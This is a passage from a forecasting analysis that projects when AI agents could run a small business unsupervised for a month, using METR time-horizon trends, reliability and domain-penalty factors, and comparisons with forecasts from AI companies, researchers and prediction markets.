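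In the dating formula, the penalty should match the threshold. For an 80% threshold, a forecaster multiplies the task's length by a reliability factor of 5.3 and a penalty of 33, for a combined multiplier of 175. Using the 50% penalty of 15 instead lowers the multiplier to 80 and makes the projected date about four months earlier. Combining the penalty of 33 with the factor of 11.6 from OpenAI's work would also be wrong, because it counts the flatter curve twice.

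### Whether the penalty stays constant

The penalty stays constant only if agents improve as fast at work as on tests, and OpenAI's figures suggest that they have at the 50% level. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to the horizon growing from 39 minutes to 2.3 hours in seven months, or doubling every 3.8 months. The slope implied by the GPT-5 figures that tdko recorded gives the same result. The four-to-eight-hour tasks give a doubling time of 3.1 months. METR's estimate for test tasks, 3.6 months, lies between the two. The penalty calculated from the shorter tasks was about 14 in March and 15 in October.

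According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that the rise may not be entirely due to better agents, because researchers may have changed what they assign to them. If researchers learned over the summer to stop making hopeless requests, the success rate would rise even with the same agents. If they became more ambitious, the agents improved faster than the figures indicate. The September report points to greater ambition, since it describes researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time.

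Naam, by contrast, finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap between forecasts and performance on real work widens every month.

The estimate of 3.8 months can't refute him, because it applies METR's slope to both months, and a fixed slope makes every horizon grow at the same rate. OpenAI's two bands allow a rough test of that assumption. The odds of success were 50% lower in the longer band than in the shorter one in March, but only 37% lower in October, so the curve had become flatter. A separate curve through each month's two points gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. At that rate, the 80% horizon would take 19 months to double, while the 50% horizon on the same curves doubled every five months.

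Naam may well be right about the 80% horizon, and the 50% horizon may still be growing at close to METR's trend. That would mean agents are completing many more of the long tasks but failing almost as many of the short ones as before. However, small changes in the data can greatly change a curve drawn through two points, especially when it extends from hours down to minutes. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, and its doubling time about six months.

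Impossible tasks could also hide progress at the 80% success level. If researchers tried more ambitious tasks and the share of impossible ones rose from 10% to 15%, the measured 80% horizon would fall by 1.2 doublings, slightly more than METR's trend predicts it would grow from June to October. For a business owner, this explanation would be much better news than a real lack of progress in reliability.

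#### Evidence from other kinds of work

In METR's 2025 paper, agents improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, as emptysqua.re points out. This supports a constant penalty, but the paper predates most of the growth in reinforcement learning. The later acceleration that Epoch AI found may not extend to business, where results are often hard to verify.

METR's range of doubling times across fields shows how much this could matter. Horizons on its main tasks grow tenfold a year at the current pace. A penalty that starts at 15 would change within a year as follows.

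| Doubling time in the field | Growth of the field's horizon in a year | Penalty after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 28-fold | 5 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 19 |
| 17 months | 1.6-fold | 93 |

If a field's doubling time is the median of four months, treating the penalty as constant causes only a small error. If it is 17 months, the slow growth soon matters more than the starting penalty, and a forecaster should use the field's own doubling time in the dating formula. Nobody has measured a doubling time for running a business. For now, the four-month median and OpenAI's 50% figures make a roughly constant penalty the most reasonable assumption, though the penalty is more likely to grow than to shrink.

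### From AI research to business

AI research is only a stand-in for business work. It shares some features that METR's tests lack, such as private context, vague requests and results that people need. But most of what OpenAI's researchers delegate to coding agents ends in code or data that someone can check, and developers train agents heavily on such work. A failed experiment usually wastes some computing time and can be run again, but a shop that offends its best supplier can't start the month over. Research agents also rarely deal with people who profit from deceiving them.

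Human help may be the most important difference. In September OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is close to METR's trend for that month, which was 28 hours. A month later, the 50% horizon without human help was still only 2.3 hours. Much of the penalty may therefore come from working without direction, as an agent would have to do during an unsupervised month. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

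In some ways, business work is easier for agents than AI research is. Research at a leading AI company is difficult for almost everyone, and the agents have to work with private code that they never saw in training. Bookkeeping, reordering stock and answering customers' questions are old and well documented. An agent also has less to learn about a small shop than about OpenAI's systems, and it can keep notes on the shop from month to month. Agents might do this routine work about as well as they do METR's tasks.

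#### A range of 1 to 100

A penalty of 1 would fit a business made up mostly of such routine work. OpenAI's monitoring tasks suggest a penalty of about 2.5, or 1.1 if METR's horizons are 2.3 times too high. For some jobs the penalty may be below 1, since agents could be better at writing product descriptions than at programming. But a month of running a business also includes hiring, bargaining and deciding what to sell. The average would fall below 1 only if agents were at least as good at those as at programming tasks of the same length, and agents in real shops have shown no sign of that.

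At the high end, a penalty of 100 would fit a business that depends on judgement or requires high reliability. Naam's ratio for Google is 41, which would rise to 94 if METR's horizons were off by a factor of 2.3. The flatter work curve gives about 80 for a 95% threshold. The penalty could be even larger for work that needs 99% reliability, or for work like designing tests, where the score was zero. Neither kind of work is typical of a small shop, so 100 is a sensible upper limit for the businesses considered here, though it would be too low for a bank.

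Naam's ratios of 133 and 177 are a poor reason to use a higher ratio, because Naam calculated them from a benchmark horizon five times as long as METR's trend supports.

A factor of 15 is the best central value for a 50% threshold. It comes from real tasks about as long as a day's work in a shop, and both bands of OpenAI's data give the same figure. The factor could be higher because business involves more deception and less checking than research. It could be lower if routine work dominates, or if many of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible. The full range from 1 to 100 covers 6.6 doublings, or 24 months at the current pace.

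## Dates under combined assumptions, and which assumption moves them most

Depending on the values that go into the dating formula, agents become able to run a business unsupervised for a month as early as June 2027 or as late as October 2037. Both dates count from a starting level of 50 hours on 1 December 2026. The other four inputs have these ranges:

- The doubling time is 3.6 months at METR's central estimate, 2.1 to 4.9 months across its interval, and 7 months at the old pace ("How fast the horizon is growing, and from what level").
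- The month's work is a task of 167 hours, with limits of 30 and 835 ("What a month of unsupervised business demands").
- The reliability factor is 1 for a 50% threshold, 5.3 for 80% and 250 for 99% ("How reliable the agent must be").
- The domain penalty is 15, with limits of 1 and 100 ("How much weaker agents are at business work than on test tasks").

### Three combinations

In the easiest combination of assumptions, the month counts as one 167-hour task, an agent needs to succeed only half the time, and business is no harder for agents than software.

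required horizon = 167 × 1 × 1 = 167 hours

doublings needed = log₂(167 ÷ 50) = log₂(3.34) = 1.74

months to wait = 3.6 × 1.74 = 6.3

That gives early June 2027. Few owners could rely on agents at that point, because half of their months would go wrong, and a penalty of 1 is hard to believe for a whole business. In March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour, METR noted that agents couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. Counting the month as a 30-hour task would put the requirement below the starting level. The formula would then give a date in September 2026, although nobody has published evidence of an agent getting through a month without help.

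The middle case keeps the 167 hours and the 3.6 months, but asks for 80% reliability and applies the penalty of 15.

required horizon = 167 × 5.3 × 15 = 13,277 hours

doublings needed = log₂(13,277 ÷ 50) = log₂(265.5) = 8.05

months to wait = 3.6 × 8.05 = 29.0

Twenty-nine months after 1 December 2026 is 1 May 2029. The required horizon equals 6.6 years of one person's work, but an agent running a shop never has to do a task that long. On METR's curve, an agent with this horizon would succeed at about 97% of 167-hour test tasks. Business work is harder for it than the tests, so it would succeed at only 80% of 167-hour business tasks.

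The hardest combination describes a firm that needs the work of five people, can tolerate one failed month in a hundred, and depends heavily on judgement. It also assumes that growth returns to its old pace.

required horizon = 835 × 250 × 100 = 20,875,000 hours

doublings needed = log₂(20,875,000 ÷ 50) = log₂(417,500) = 18.67

months to wait = 7 × 18.67 = 130.7

The projected date is late October 2037. An agent that met this requirement would fail about one in 4,400 test tasks of 835 hours each, and no one could build enough of these tasks to verify that rate.

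### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the middle case and changes a single input in each row.

| Change to the middle case | Doublings needed | Months to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 29.0 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 2.1 months | 8.05 | 16.9 | April 2028 |
| Doubling time of 4.9 months | 8.05 | 39.5 | March 2030 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 8.05 | 56.4 | August 2031 |
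| Reliability threshold of 50% | 5.65 | 20.3 | August 2028 |
| Reliability threshold of 99% | 13.61 | 49.0 | January 2031 |
| Domain penalty of 1 | 4.15 | 14.9 | February 2028 |
| Domain penalty of 100 | 10.79 | 38.8 | February 2030 |
| Business month of 30 hours | 5.58 | 20.1 | August 2028 |
| Business month of 835 hours | 10.37 | 37.3 | January 2030 |

If the old seven-month pace is still possible, the doubling time moves the date most, by about 40 months between the earliest and latest dates. If the doubling time must fall within METR's current interval, it moves the date by about 23 months, and reliability matters most, at about 29. The domain penalty moves the date by 24 months and the hours by 17. If the starting level is too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, the date could be as early as December 2028 or as late as September 2029.

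So the ranking depends on whether growth could return to one doubling every seven months. When METR (2026) combined its newer measurements with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it still found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, so the old test suite does not explain the slow long-run average. But an average that goes back to 2019 is weak evidence about 2027. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets, which is a better reason to keep the seven-month case.

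Such a slowdown would probably start later than 1 December 2026, the date from which the table's seven-month row applies the old pace. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months until December 2027 and every seven months after that, 3.3 of the 8.05 doublings happen in the first year. The remaining 4.7 take 33 months, which puts the middle case in September 2030, eleven months earlier than in the table.

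The owner sets the required reliability, unlike the doubling time and the penalty. The owner of a small online shop who has decided that 80% is enough can ignore the 29 months. The doubling time and the penalty for agents being weaker at the shop's work remain uncertain, and they matter about equally within METR's interval.

Whether reliability moves the date more than the penalty does also depends on the shape of the success curve. If agents fail at a constant rate per hour of work, going from 50% to 99% reliability takes 6.1 doublings instead of 8.0, and the spread between the 50% and 99% dates shrinks to 22 months, slightly less than the penalty's spread. Ord's preferred Weibull curve makes a 99% threshold about 20 times more demanding than the logistic curve does, which would widen the spread to 44 months and put the 99% date in April 2032.

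The penalty's range may be narrower for a particular shop than for business in general. If an agent must run the shop by clicking through web pages, its work may resemble visual computer use, where METR reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. The middle case would then fall between October 2029 and February 2030. An agent with direct access to the shop's order system would avoid much of this difficulty.

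The 30-hour row treats the month as a single task. If the month is a chain of 30 different one-hour jobs, an 80% chance of finishing it without a failure requires a horizon of about 370 hours before the penalty, and the date moves from August to December 2028. If the agent repeats the same job every day, a horizon of about 44 hours may be enough, and the date would be January 2028.

### Why the doubling time matters more for harder jobs

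With a separate term for each requirement, the dating formula reads:

months to wait = doubling time × [log₂(hours ÷ 50) + log₂(reliability factor) + log₂(domain penalty)]

In the middle case, the three terms are 1.740, 2.406 and 3.907, which add up to 8.053 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, they add about 6, 9 and 14 months to the wait. The doubling time multiplies the whole sum, so changing it moves the date more when the sum is large.

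Applying the same four doubling times to each of the three combinations shows the effect.

| Doubling time | Easiest job | Middle job | Hardest job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | March 2027 | April 2028 | March 2030 |
| 3.6 months | June 2027 | May 2029 | July 2032 |
| 4.9 months | August 2027 | March 2030 | July 2034 |
| 7 months | December 2027 | August 2031 | October 2037 |

The date moves by less than nine months between the top and bottom rows for the easiest job, and by more than seven and a half years for the hardest. The dispute about the pace of AI progress matters a great deal for a bank, but it makes little practical difference for the easiest job, where an owner would do better to think about what counts as success.

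METR's interval for the doubling time is 2.8 months wide, so each doubling a job needs adds 2.8 months to the spread in projected dates. The spread from reliability is about 29 months however many doublings the job needs, so the doubling time has the larger effect beyond about ten doublings. Including the seven-month case widens the range of doubling times to 4.9 months and lowers that threshold to about six doublings, which is why the doubling time already has the larger effect in the middle case.

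Slower growth also makes every other disagreement shift the dates more. Going from 50% to 99% reliability takes 29 months at the central pace, 56 months if horizons double every seven months, and 17 months if they double every 2.1 months. Two forecasters who agree on the fastest of these paces can therefore disagree about the penalty by a factor of ten and still give dates within seven months of each other.

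### If the pace of growth changes

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the middle case becomes

months to wait = 3.6 × (1 − 0.9^8.05) ÷ 0.1 = about 21

and if each takes 10% more time, it becomes

months to wait = 3.6 × (1.1^8.05 − 1) ÷ 0.1 = about 42

The dates are August 2028 and May 2030, compared with May 2029 at a constant pace. The 21 months between them are close to the spread from METR's interval, so uncertainty about whether the doubling time will change matters about as much as uncertainty about its current value.

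For the hardest job, the date depends most on whether doubling times shrink or lengthen. The job requires 18.67 doublings, which would take 31 months if each were shorter than the last and almost 15 years if each were longer. That puts the job within reach in either mid-2029 or September 2041. The later date falls after October 2037, the date if the old pace held constant, even though growth starts at almost twice that pace.

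Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow it later. Past forecasts also give reason for caution about steep acceleration. A commenter on tdko's posts noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached only 31 minutes that November, three doublings short. But the 10% case is much milder than that curve, and METR's later measurements do show faster growth.

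#### If business work improves more slowly than software

The middle case also assumes that agents improve at business work as fast as they do on tests. In METR's comparison of different fields, the slowest doubling time was 17 months. If agents improve that slowly at business work, the penalty of 15 applies only at the start. Agents begin with a business horizon of 3.3 hours (50 ÷ 15) and need one of 885 hours (167 × 5.3). That is still 8.05 doublings, but at 17 months each they take 137 months, which moves the date to April 2038. This is half a year later than the hardest combination, even though the job is running an ordinary shop with an 80% threshold.

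The two trends are unlikely to both continue for that long. By April 2038 the test horizon would have doubled 38 times and the business horizon eight times, so the penalty would have grown from a factor of 15 to a factor of about 16 billion. Long before then, agents that far ahead in software would probably have helped to build agents that are better at business, or the software trend would have slowed. The 17-month case is more useful as a warning about the next few years than as a forecast for 2038. If the business horizon instead doubled every four months, the median across METR's fields, the middle case would give a date of August 2029, three months later than with a constant penalty.

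Slow improvement in reliability at work, which Naam claims is happening, could have a similar effect. If the 80% horizon at OpenAI kept doubling every 19 months, as the rough curve through its two bands of tasks suggests, agents would reach 167 hours in mid-2041. But if they had completed 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the same method would give a date in early 2031. The method can't support a forecast when a change of three percentage points in one success rate moves the date by ten years, so a longer series of 80% measurements from real work would be valuable.

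### Assumptions that depend on one another

Changing one input while holding the others still can mislead, because some of them are linked.

The starting level and the penalty are the most closely linked assumptions, because both depend on METR's horizons. The penalty of 15 is METR's trend value for October, 35 hours, divided by the 2.3 hours that OpenAI's data imply. If METR's horizons are 2.3 times too high, which ErnestScribbler found possible, the starting level falls from 50 hours to 22 and the penalty falls from 15 to 6.5. Dividing the starting level by the penalty still gives about 3.3 hours, so the date remains May 2029.

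The middle case therefore extrapolates from OpenAI's record of delegated research and takes only the growth rate and the reliability factor from METR. The nine-month range for the starting level applies only if the penalty comes from another source. It matters more whether 2.3 hours is the right figure and whether running a shop is about as hard for agents as doing AI research.

The hours, the threshold and the penalty are linked because they all depend on the kind of business. A small online shop that sells the same goods every week might need a task length of 30 hours, 80% reliability and a penalty of 2.5, the value that OpenAI's monitoring tasks suggest. The required horizon is then 398 hours, and the date is October 2027. A firm that holds customers' money is likely to have more staff, need higher reliability and face more decisions that call for judgement. The hardest column of the table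 would apply to it, which gives a date of July 2032 at the same 3.6 months per doubling. Both of these extreme combinations describe ordinary kinds of company, so they are less rare than they would be if the three inputs were independent. A single date for "a business" therefore averages over firms whose dates are almost five years apart.

The doubling time may also be linked to the penalty. If horizons on tests grow quickly because developers train agents on work that a program can check, horizons on business work may grow more slowly. For example, if test horizons double every 2.1 months and business horizons every 4 months, the middle case would arrive in August 2029, but a forecaster who used 2.1 months with a constant penalty would expect it in April 2028. If growth speeds up because AI is improving research methods in general, business horizons should grow faster too, and the earlier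 date would be reasonable.

Whether a slowdown changes the penalty depends on its cause. A shortage of computing power would probably hold back agents in every field, leaving the penalty about the same. But if developers run out of useful programming tasks to train on, they may turn to business tasks, and the penalty could shrink as the main trend slows. The dates in the seven-month row would then be too late.

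### Counting reliability twice

The middle case correctly applies the reliability factor of 5.3 only once. The penalty is based on two 50% horizons, 35 hours and 2.3 hours, so it doesn't already include an allowance for reliability.

The starting level of 50 hours is a 50% horizon, so a penalty taken from 80% horizons, such as Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI, must also be multiplied by 5.3. The combined factor of 175 gives a date in September 2029.

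METR's 50% horizon of 35 hours is 175 times Naam's 80% horizon of 12 minutes for work at OpenAI, but this ratio already includes the drop from 50% to 80% reliability. Treating it as a domain penalty and multiplying it by 5.3 would count that drop twice, giving a factor of 928 and a date in May 2030, almost nine months too late. The error is easy to make because headlines about the trend usually quote the 50% horizon, while companies that deploy agents care about higher success rates.

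One way to avoid it is to leave out both factors and start from the 80% horizon at work, which is 12 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 9.7 doublings, or 35 months at the central pace. The date is again September 2029, counting from early October 2026, when the trend value was 35 hours.

If one in ten of the tasks at OpenAI was impossible, the 80% penalty falls from 33 to 14, but the date stays within a few weeks of May 2029.

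If the penalty rises with the reliability threshold, the threshold moves the date more than it does in the one-at-a-time table. A 99% threshold would come with a penalty of about 200, which would move the date from January 2031 to February 2032. The spread between 50% and 99% would grow from 29 months to 42, close to the 45-month spread from the doubling time when the seven-month case is included and the middle case uses a penalty of 33. But the penalty of 200 is an extrapolation, so this is weaker evidence than the original ranking.

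### Requirements beyond the longest test task

The longest tasks in the suite that Kinniment and colleagues used would take a person 200 hours. The middle case requires eight doublings from the starting level of 50 hours. The first two reach 200 hours, and the other six go past the length of any task METR has. New suites also saturate quickly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, describes the suite introduced that January as already nearly saturated.

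Extrapolating this far assumes that each doubling of the horizon will be about as hard as the last. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, which covers 3.9 doublings, suggests how the date could change if that assumption is wrong. If an equally wide stretch lay somewhere between 200 and 13,000 hours and agents crossed it almost at once, the middle case would arrive 14 months early, in February 2028. If that stretch were twice as hard as the trend assumes, the middle case would arrive in July 2030.

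Researchers could test whether agents have reached the middle case without using a 13,000-hour task, by checking whether they succeed at 97% of tasks of about 167 hours. But this test would have the same problems as measuring a 99% horizon. The conversion from 13,000 hours to 167 also relies on the logistic curve at a success rate where small differences in the curve's shape matter a lot.

A plateau would be a more serious problem. If growth levelled off at a horizon of 5,000 hours, the middle case would never arrive, which no version of the formula used here would predict. METR sees no sign of a plateau, but notes that small changes in data from the early part of a curve that levels off produce wildly different estimates of its ceiling. The lack of a visible plateau is therefore a good reason to assume exponential growth for the next few doublings, but a weaker reason to assume it for the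 last few of the eighteen.

Even without a plateau, the choice of growth curve can move a distant date by years. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimated when agents would reach a horizon of 125 years. Steady exponential growth gave a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033. A curve that bends upwards fitted the past data equally well and gave an interval from July 2028 to March 2032. The middle case needs a horizon of only 6.6 working years, so the two curves would have less time to diverge before reaching it.

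### How precise the dates are

The formula gives a date to the month, but none of its inputs is accurate enough to justify that precision. METR's January revision rounds a doubling time of 196 days, or about 6.4 months, to seven months. Over the 8.05 doublings of the middle case, this rounding alone moves the projected date from March to August 2031. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times change by less than 10%, which is reassuring about the trend, but 10% of 29 months is still almost three months.

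The horizon estimates are rougher. METR's January note says that their error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction and are wider for recent models. The note leaves open whether the true horizon of the Claude model then at the frontier was 3.5 hours or 6.5. At the current pace, horizons grow by that much in three months.

Data from 2026 provide a short test of the method. In January, Cotra noted that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The trend value is now 50 hours. A forecast based on the long-run doubling time would have dated today's level about nine months too late, even though it looked less than a year ahead. The middle case looks further ahead, almost two and a half years, through a range of tasks that no one has tested.

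For a shop with a fixed threshold of 80% and a 167-hour month, the main unknowns are the doubling time and the penalty. The most favourable values, a doubling time of 2.1 months and a penalty of 1, give August 2027. The least favourable doubling time in METR's interval, 4.9 months, with a penalty of 100 gives April 2031. The two are unlikely to both be at their limits. If their errors are independent, the half-ranges of about 11 and 12 months combine to about 16 months, because independent errors add as squares. The range is then December 2027 to September 2030. This calculation treats the limits on the penalty as equally well founded as METR's statistical interval, but they are less so, and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

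## What developers and forecasters expect

Almost nobody has published a date for when AI could run a business unsupervised for a month. Companies and forecasters have dated other milestones, such as an automated AI researcher, a billion-dollar company with one employee, or AI that beats professionals in every office job. Their dates range from early 2027 to the 2060s. The dates differ partly because the milestones vary in how much the AI has to do and whether a person still supervises it, but forecasters also disagree widely about similar milestones.

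### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI has the most precise target. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had created the intern-level assistant, which carries out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

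Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured it and graded the result. The definition is also lenient, since people specify the task and steer the work. An agent could meet it while needing help on most of its longer tasks.

The AI researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 would also work under human supervision. OpenAI says that people currently set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. An equivalent agent in a shop would handle the ordering and the customers, while the owner decided what to sell and stepped in when something went wrong. OpenAI could therefore meet its target without having an agent that can run a business unsupervised for a month.

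Anthropic has run more shops with agents than OpenAI has, but it hasn't predicted when the agents will need no help. After its first office experiment in 2025, it wrote that it would not hire Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, but that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon.

Anthropic's dated forecast is broader. In 2025 the company said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on its own for days or weeks. Such a system could probably run a shop, so the forecast implies a date even earlier than June 2027, the date projected under the easiest combination of assumptions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the forecast in testable terms and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction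 at all, but wishes the company had also predicted intermediate steps, which would have shown sooner whether it was on course.

### One-person billion-dollar companies

Altman said in early 2024 that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the first year a one-person company would be worth a billion dollars. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted 2026 when asked in a May 2025 interview, and repeated the prediction in 2026.

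The prediction looks likely to fail. In mid-2026, the Manifold prediction market *What will be the first one-person company* was still open, and its few traders put 75% on "Other" rather than on any named company. The solo businesses that journalists have described are much smaller. Ben Broca's company in Sausalito, California, for example, sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. According to 新浪财经's *AI助力"一人公司"崛起* (2026), a Chinese financial report, Broca founded it in December 2025, has hired nobody, and has 10,000 paying customers. Its revenue may reach $10 million in 2026, so a billion-dollar valuation would be 100 times that revenue.

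Solo businesses are growing quickly, though. According to figures from the payments company Stripe cited in the same report, the number of solo operators on its platform with more than $1 million in annual revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with more than $10 million nearly tripled.

Even if Amodei turned out to be right, a one-person company would still involve a person. Broca's agents answer email, write code, sign up customers and issue refunds when something breaks, but he says he makes the decisions alone. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes other founders whose agents answer sales emails and monitor the finances. One person with many agents could build a very valuable company even if none of the agents could run it for a month, and an agent could run a shop worth very little for a month unsupervised.

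In the comments on Manifold's prediction market *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?*, one user asked what would happen if some companies had no people but none had exactly one. Another replied that a human might own the AI while the AI built and ran the company. That arrangement would be close to an unsupervised business, but the market's question was only about how many people were on the payroll.

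### Forecasts of AI that replaces experts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, comes closest to forecasting when AI could run a business unsupervised. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027. The second is AI that can automate all white-collar work, which they give a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Running a small shop is white-collar work apart from the physical tasks, so the second forecast implies roughly even odds that an agent will be able to manage one unsupervised for a month by then.

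The forecasters place the two milestones close together because they expect the superhuman researcher to build better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a system that only does AI research to lead quickly to one that does everything else, for the same reason. An agent might therefore learn to run shops even if developers have trained few agents to do so.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

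- Extending the recent growth in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which ideas to test, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that staff report from using AI gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 if it has to match a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in November 2026. It gives a later date if it also has to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

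These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and METR's assessment of that company influenced the forecasters most. METR estimated that Anthropic's test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR tried other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, which would remove most of the reason for moving the forecasts.

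Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people moved their dates in the right direction after METR's report, but he worries that some are overreacting and says many of the changes should have come months earlier.

#### The panel of experts and superforecasters

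A much larger group expects a similar milestone about two decades later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Respondents forecast when a commercially available system will be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The milestone counts as reached when most of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

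The median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The median expert puts a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

The experts' 2050 date is conditional, but headlines that cite it leave out the condition. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the condition is met lowers the chance by 2050 from 50% to 40%, and by 2065 from 75% to 60%. If one forecaster held all these median views, the overall chance would pass 50% only in the late 2050s.

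A system could also pass the panel's test and still fail at running a shop. It may do worse than professionals on a tenth of a manager's tasks, and if those include hiring or dealing with fraud, its mistakes could ruin the shop's month. But it is much more likely that an agent will master running one small shop long before AI masters every occupation, so the panel's date is a poor guide to when an agent could first run a shop unsupervised for a month.

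#### Prediction markets on companies run by AI

The closest public question, on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks when an AI chief executive will openly run a company worth more than a given amount (will_aldred, 2024, *When will the first company with a market cap above the given*). In late 2025, the forecasts were August 2050 for a company worth $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth $1 trillion, based on only 18 forecasters.

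The billion-dollar threshold excludes businesses like Andon Market, where an agent already has the title of manager. Shareholders and regulators would also have to accept an AI as chief executive, which may take much longer than building a capable one. An AI could also hold the title while a human board reviewed its decisions every week. The 2050 date is therefore mostly a forecast of when large companies will give an AI formal authority.

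Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* isolates autonomy better. It resolves yes if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind reports by the end of 2027 that an agent started and managed a training run costing over $1 million with no human approving individual steps. The market price implied a 31% chance in May 2026, but hardly anyone had traded. A training run also differs from a business because the agent gets constant measurements of how it is doing and no customers try to trick it.

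### The dates in doublings

The dating formula can also start from a forecast date. Dividing the months until that date by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that would occur by then. The middle case, a 167-hour business month at 80% reliability with a domain penalty of 15, requires 8.05 doublings, so dividing the same months by 8.05 gives the doubling time needed to reach it by the forecast date. The table treats the panel's years as mid-year dates.

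| Forecast and milestone | Months from December 2026 | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Doubling time that would put the middle case on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: all white-collar work, even odds by the end of 2027 | 13 | 3.6 | 1.6 months |
| OpenAI: supervised AI researcher, March 2028 | 15 | 4.2 | 1.9 months |
| Superforecasters: every office occupation, 2047 | 247 | 69 | 31 months |
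| Experts: every office occupation, 2050 | 283 | 79 | 35 months |
| Metaculus: AI chief executive of a $1 billion company, August 2050 | 284 | 79 | 35 months |

OpenAI's target fits METR's trend well. On that trend, the 50% horizon would be about 900 hours by 1 March 2028. An agent needs a 50% horizon of 885 hours to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person one work-month, provided the work is no harder for it than METR's test tasks.

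A penalty of 1 is reasonable for OpenAI's goal because a person will supervise the agent, and with human direction the research intern already handled tasks about as long as METR's trend predicted. Without direction, the penalty of 15 applies, and the same agent in March 2028 would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 11 hours. Overcoming that penalty takes the 14 months between OpenAI's target and the middle case's date of May 2029.

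OpenAI's two goals are 18 months apart. At the current pace METR measures, a system that handles three-day tasks (24 hours of work) in September 2026 would handle 768-hour tasks by March 2028, more than four months of work for one person. At the pre-2024 pace of one doubling every seven months, it would handle 143-hour tasks, a little under a month of work. Many people would call either system a researcher, so OpenAI might be able to declare success even if progress slowed to the earlier pace.

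The AI Futures Project's forecast requires faster progress than the current trend. For the middle case to arrive by the end of 2027, horizons would have to double every 1.6 months on average, faster than the 2.1 months at the fast end of METR's interval. If the first doubling took 3.6 months, each later one would have to take about 25% less time than the one before, compared with 10% in the accelerating case and about 7% since GPT-4. An AI that had taken over AI research might speed up progress that much. Forecasters who doubt that such an AI will arrive in 2027 have little reason to expect unsupervised businesses that year.

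This group's forecasts can be translated only roughly into time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They note that people strongly disagree about how far the horizon trend will bend upwards. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

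The translation does not work for the panel. Sixty-nine doublings from 50 hours give a horizon of about 10²² hours, which is more labour than any job requires and would take the world's entire workforce billions of years. The panel must expect either that the trend will slow sharply or that progress on test tasks will carry over poorly to other work.

### How the panel could be right

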